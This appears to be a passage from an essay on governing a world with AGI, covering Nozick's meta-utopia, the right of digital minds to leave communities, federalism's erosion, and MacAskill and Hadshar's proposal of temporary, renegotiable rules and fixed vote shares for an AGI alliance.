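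The right to leave a community protects people who know about other communities and are able to join them. Nozick accepted that children were a difficulty, since they would have to learn about other ways of life and their own community might not want them to. In 1972, for example, the US Supreme Court allowed Amish parents, members of a strict Christian community, to take their children out of school at about the age of 14. Those children could legally leave the community as adults, but with less schooling than most Americans and at the risk of losing contact with their families.

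Ramsahoye (2026), in *The Mechanics of Meta-Utopia?*, revisits Nozick's proposal for a world with AGI. In this version, the outcome depends on how well each society preserves its culture and how easily people and ideas cross its borders:

| | Borders mostly closed | Borders mostly open |
|---|---|---|
| **Strong local cultures** | Each society seals itself off and traps its members | Societies stay different, and people and ideas move between them |
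| **Weak local cultures** | Societies lose their character and nothing new replaces it | One culture spreads everywhere |

Ramsahoye favours strong cultures with fairly open borders, but this combination may be hard to maintain. A society that fears losing its culture has a reason to close its borders, and AI could help it screen every message from outside. The society could also design minds that would never want to leave, in which case the number of departures would not indicate how well it treated them.

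Digital minds would also face practical obstacles to leaving. They need computers to run on, so they could leave only if another community agreed to host them. Their old community might also keep a copy, which would still be trapped there. To protect digital minds, the central authority would have to inspect computers, regulate the design of minds and guarantee refuge. It would also have to supervise schools to protect children. Each of these powers would make the right to leave more effective, but would also take the central authority further from the limited role Nozick gave it.

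### Can anything hold the central government back?

The usual way to limit a central government is a federal constitution, which reserves some powers for the regions. Somin objects that such limits tend to erode. In the United States, Canada and Australia, the central government has become much more powerful. Crises create demands for central action, and politicians who defend local powers in opposition often stop doing so once their party controls the central government. Somin admits that federalism has still kept many governments less centralised than they would otherwise have been.

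Callander and Harstad see the same trend as a strength. They cite the political scientist William Riker, who surveyed the world's federations in 1964 and concluded that those that became more centralised did better than those that became less centralised. Both sides may be partly right, since centralisation can spread a good policy to every region but also removes the alternatives that might reveal a later mistake.

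Existing federations are also too optimistic a guide to how a world federation would work, because foreign countries help to check their central governments. The regions of a world federation would have no such help, so they would need stronger powers, such as control of some taxes, courts and security forces. But regions with enough force to resist the centre could use it to protect local cruelty, as slaveholding states tried to do in the American Civil War. If they could defeat the centre, the world order would no longer be a singleton by Bostrom's definition.

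Ramsahoye also supports an online parliament in which AI systems would represent different cultures. This could give small cultures a voice, but not, by itself, the power to refuse a decision. Whoever controlled the AI systems could also change the views they presented.

Another approach is to avoid permanent arrangements. In the Forethought note on AGI and world government, MacAskill and Hadshar suggest that an alliance building AGI should start with temporary rules and a binding agreement to renegotiate them after a set number of years. Their model is Intelsat, the international satellite organisation, which governments founded on interim terms in 1964 and reorganised under a permanent agreement in the early 1970s. They expect people to design better institutions with more time and help from advanced AI.

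A deadline makes gradual erosion harder, because the central authority needs renewed consent to continue. But someone must be able to enforce the deadline. Intelsat could not use its satellites to conquer its members, whereas an AGI project might control most of the world's military power by the time its first term ended. The deadline would be more credible if each partner could shut down part of the system, or if the AI would refuse orders from a board whose term had expired. Even then, the partners might renew a bad arrangement because they all benefited from it.

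MacAskill and Hadshar also propose giving each country in the alliance a fixed share of the votes. If every person had one vote, a country could seize control by creating huge numbers of digital citizens. But they acknowledge that fixed shares can become unfair. Suppose a country with 10 per cent of the votes grows until it has 60 per cent of the alliance's population. Each of its citizens would then have about a thirteenth as much voting power as a citizen elsewhere. If most of the new citizens were digital minds, fixed shares would leave them with little power to object to how governments treated them.
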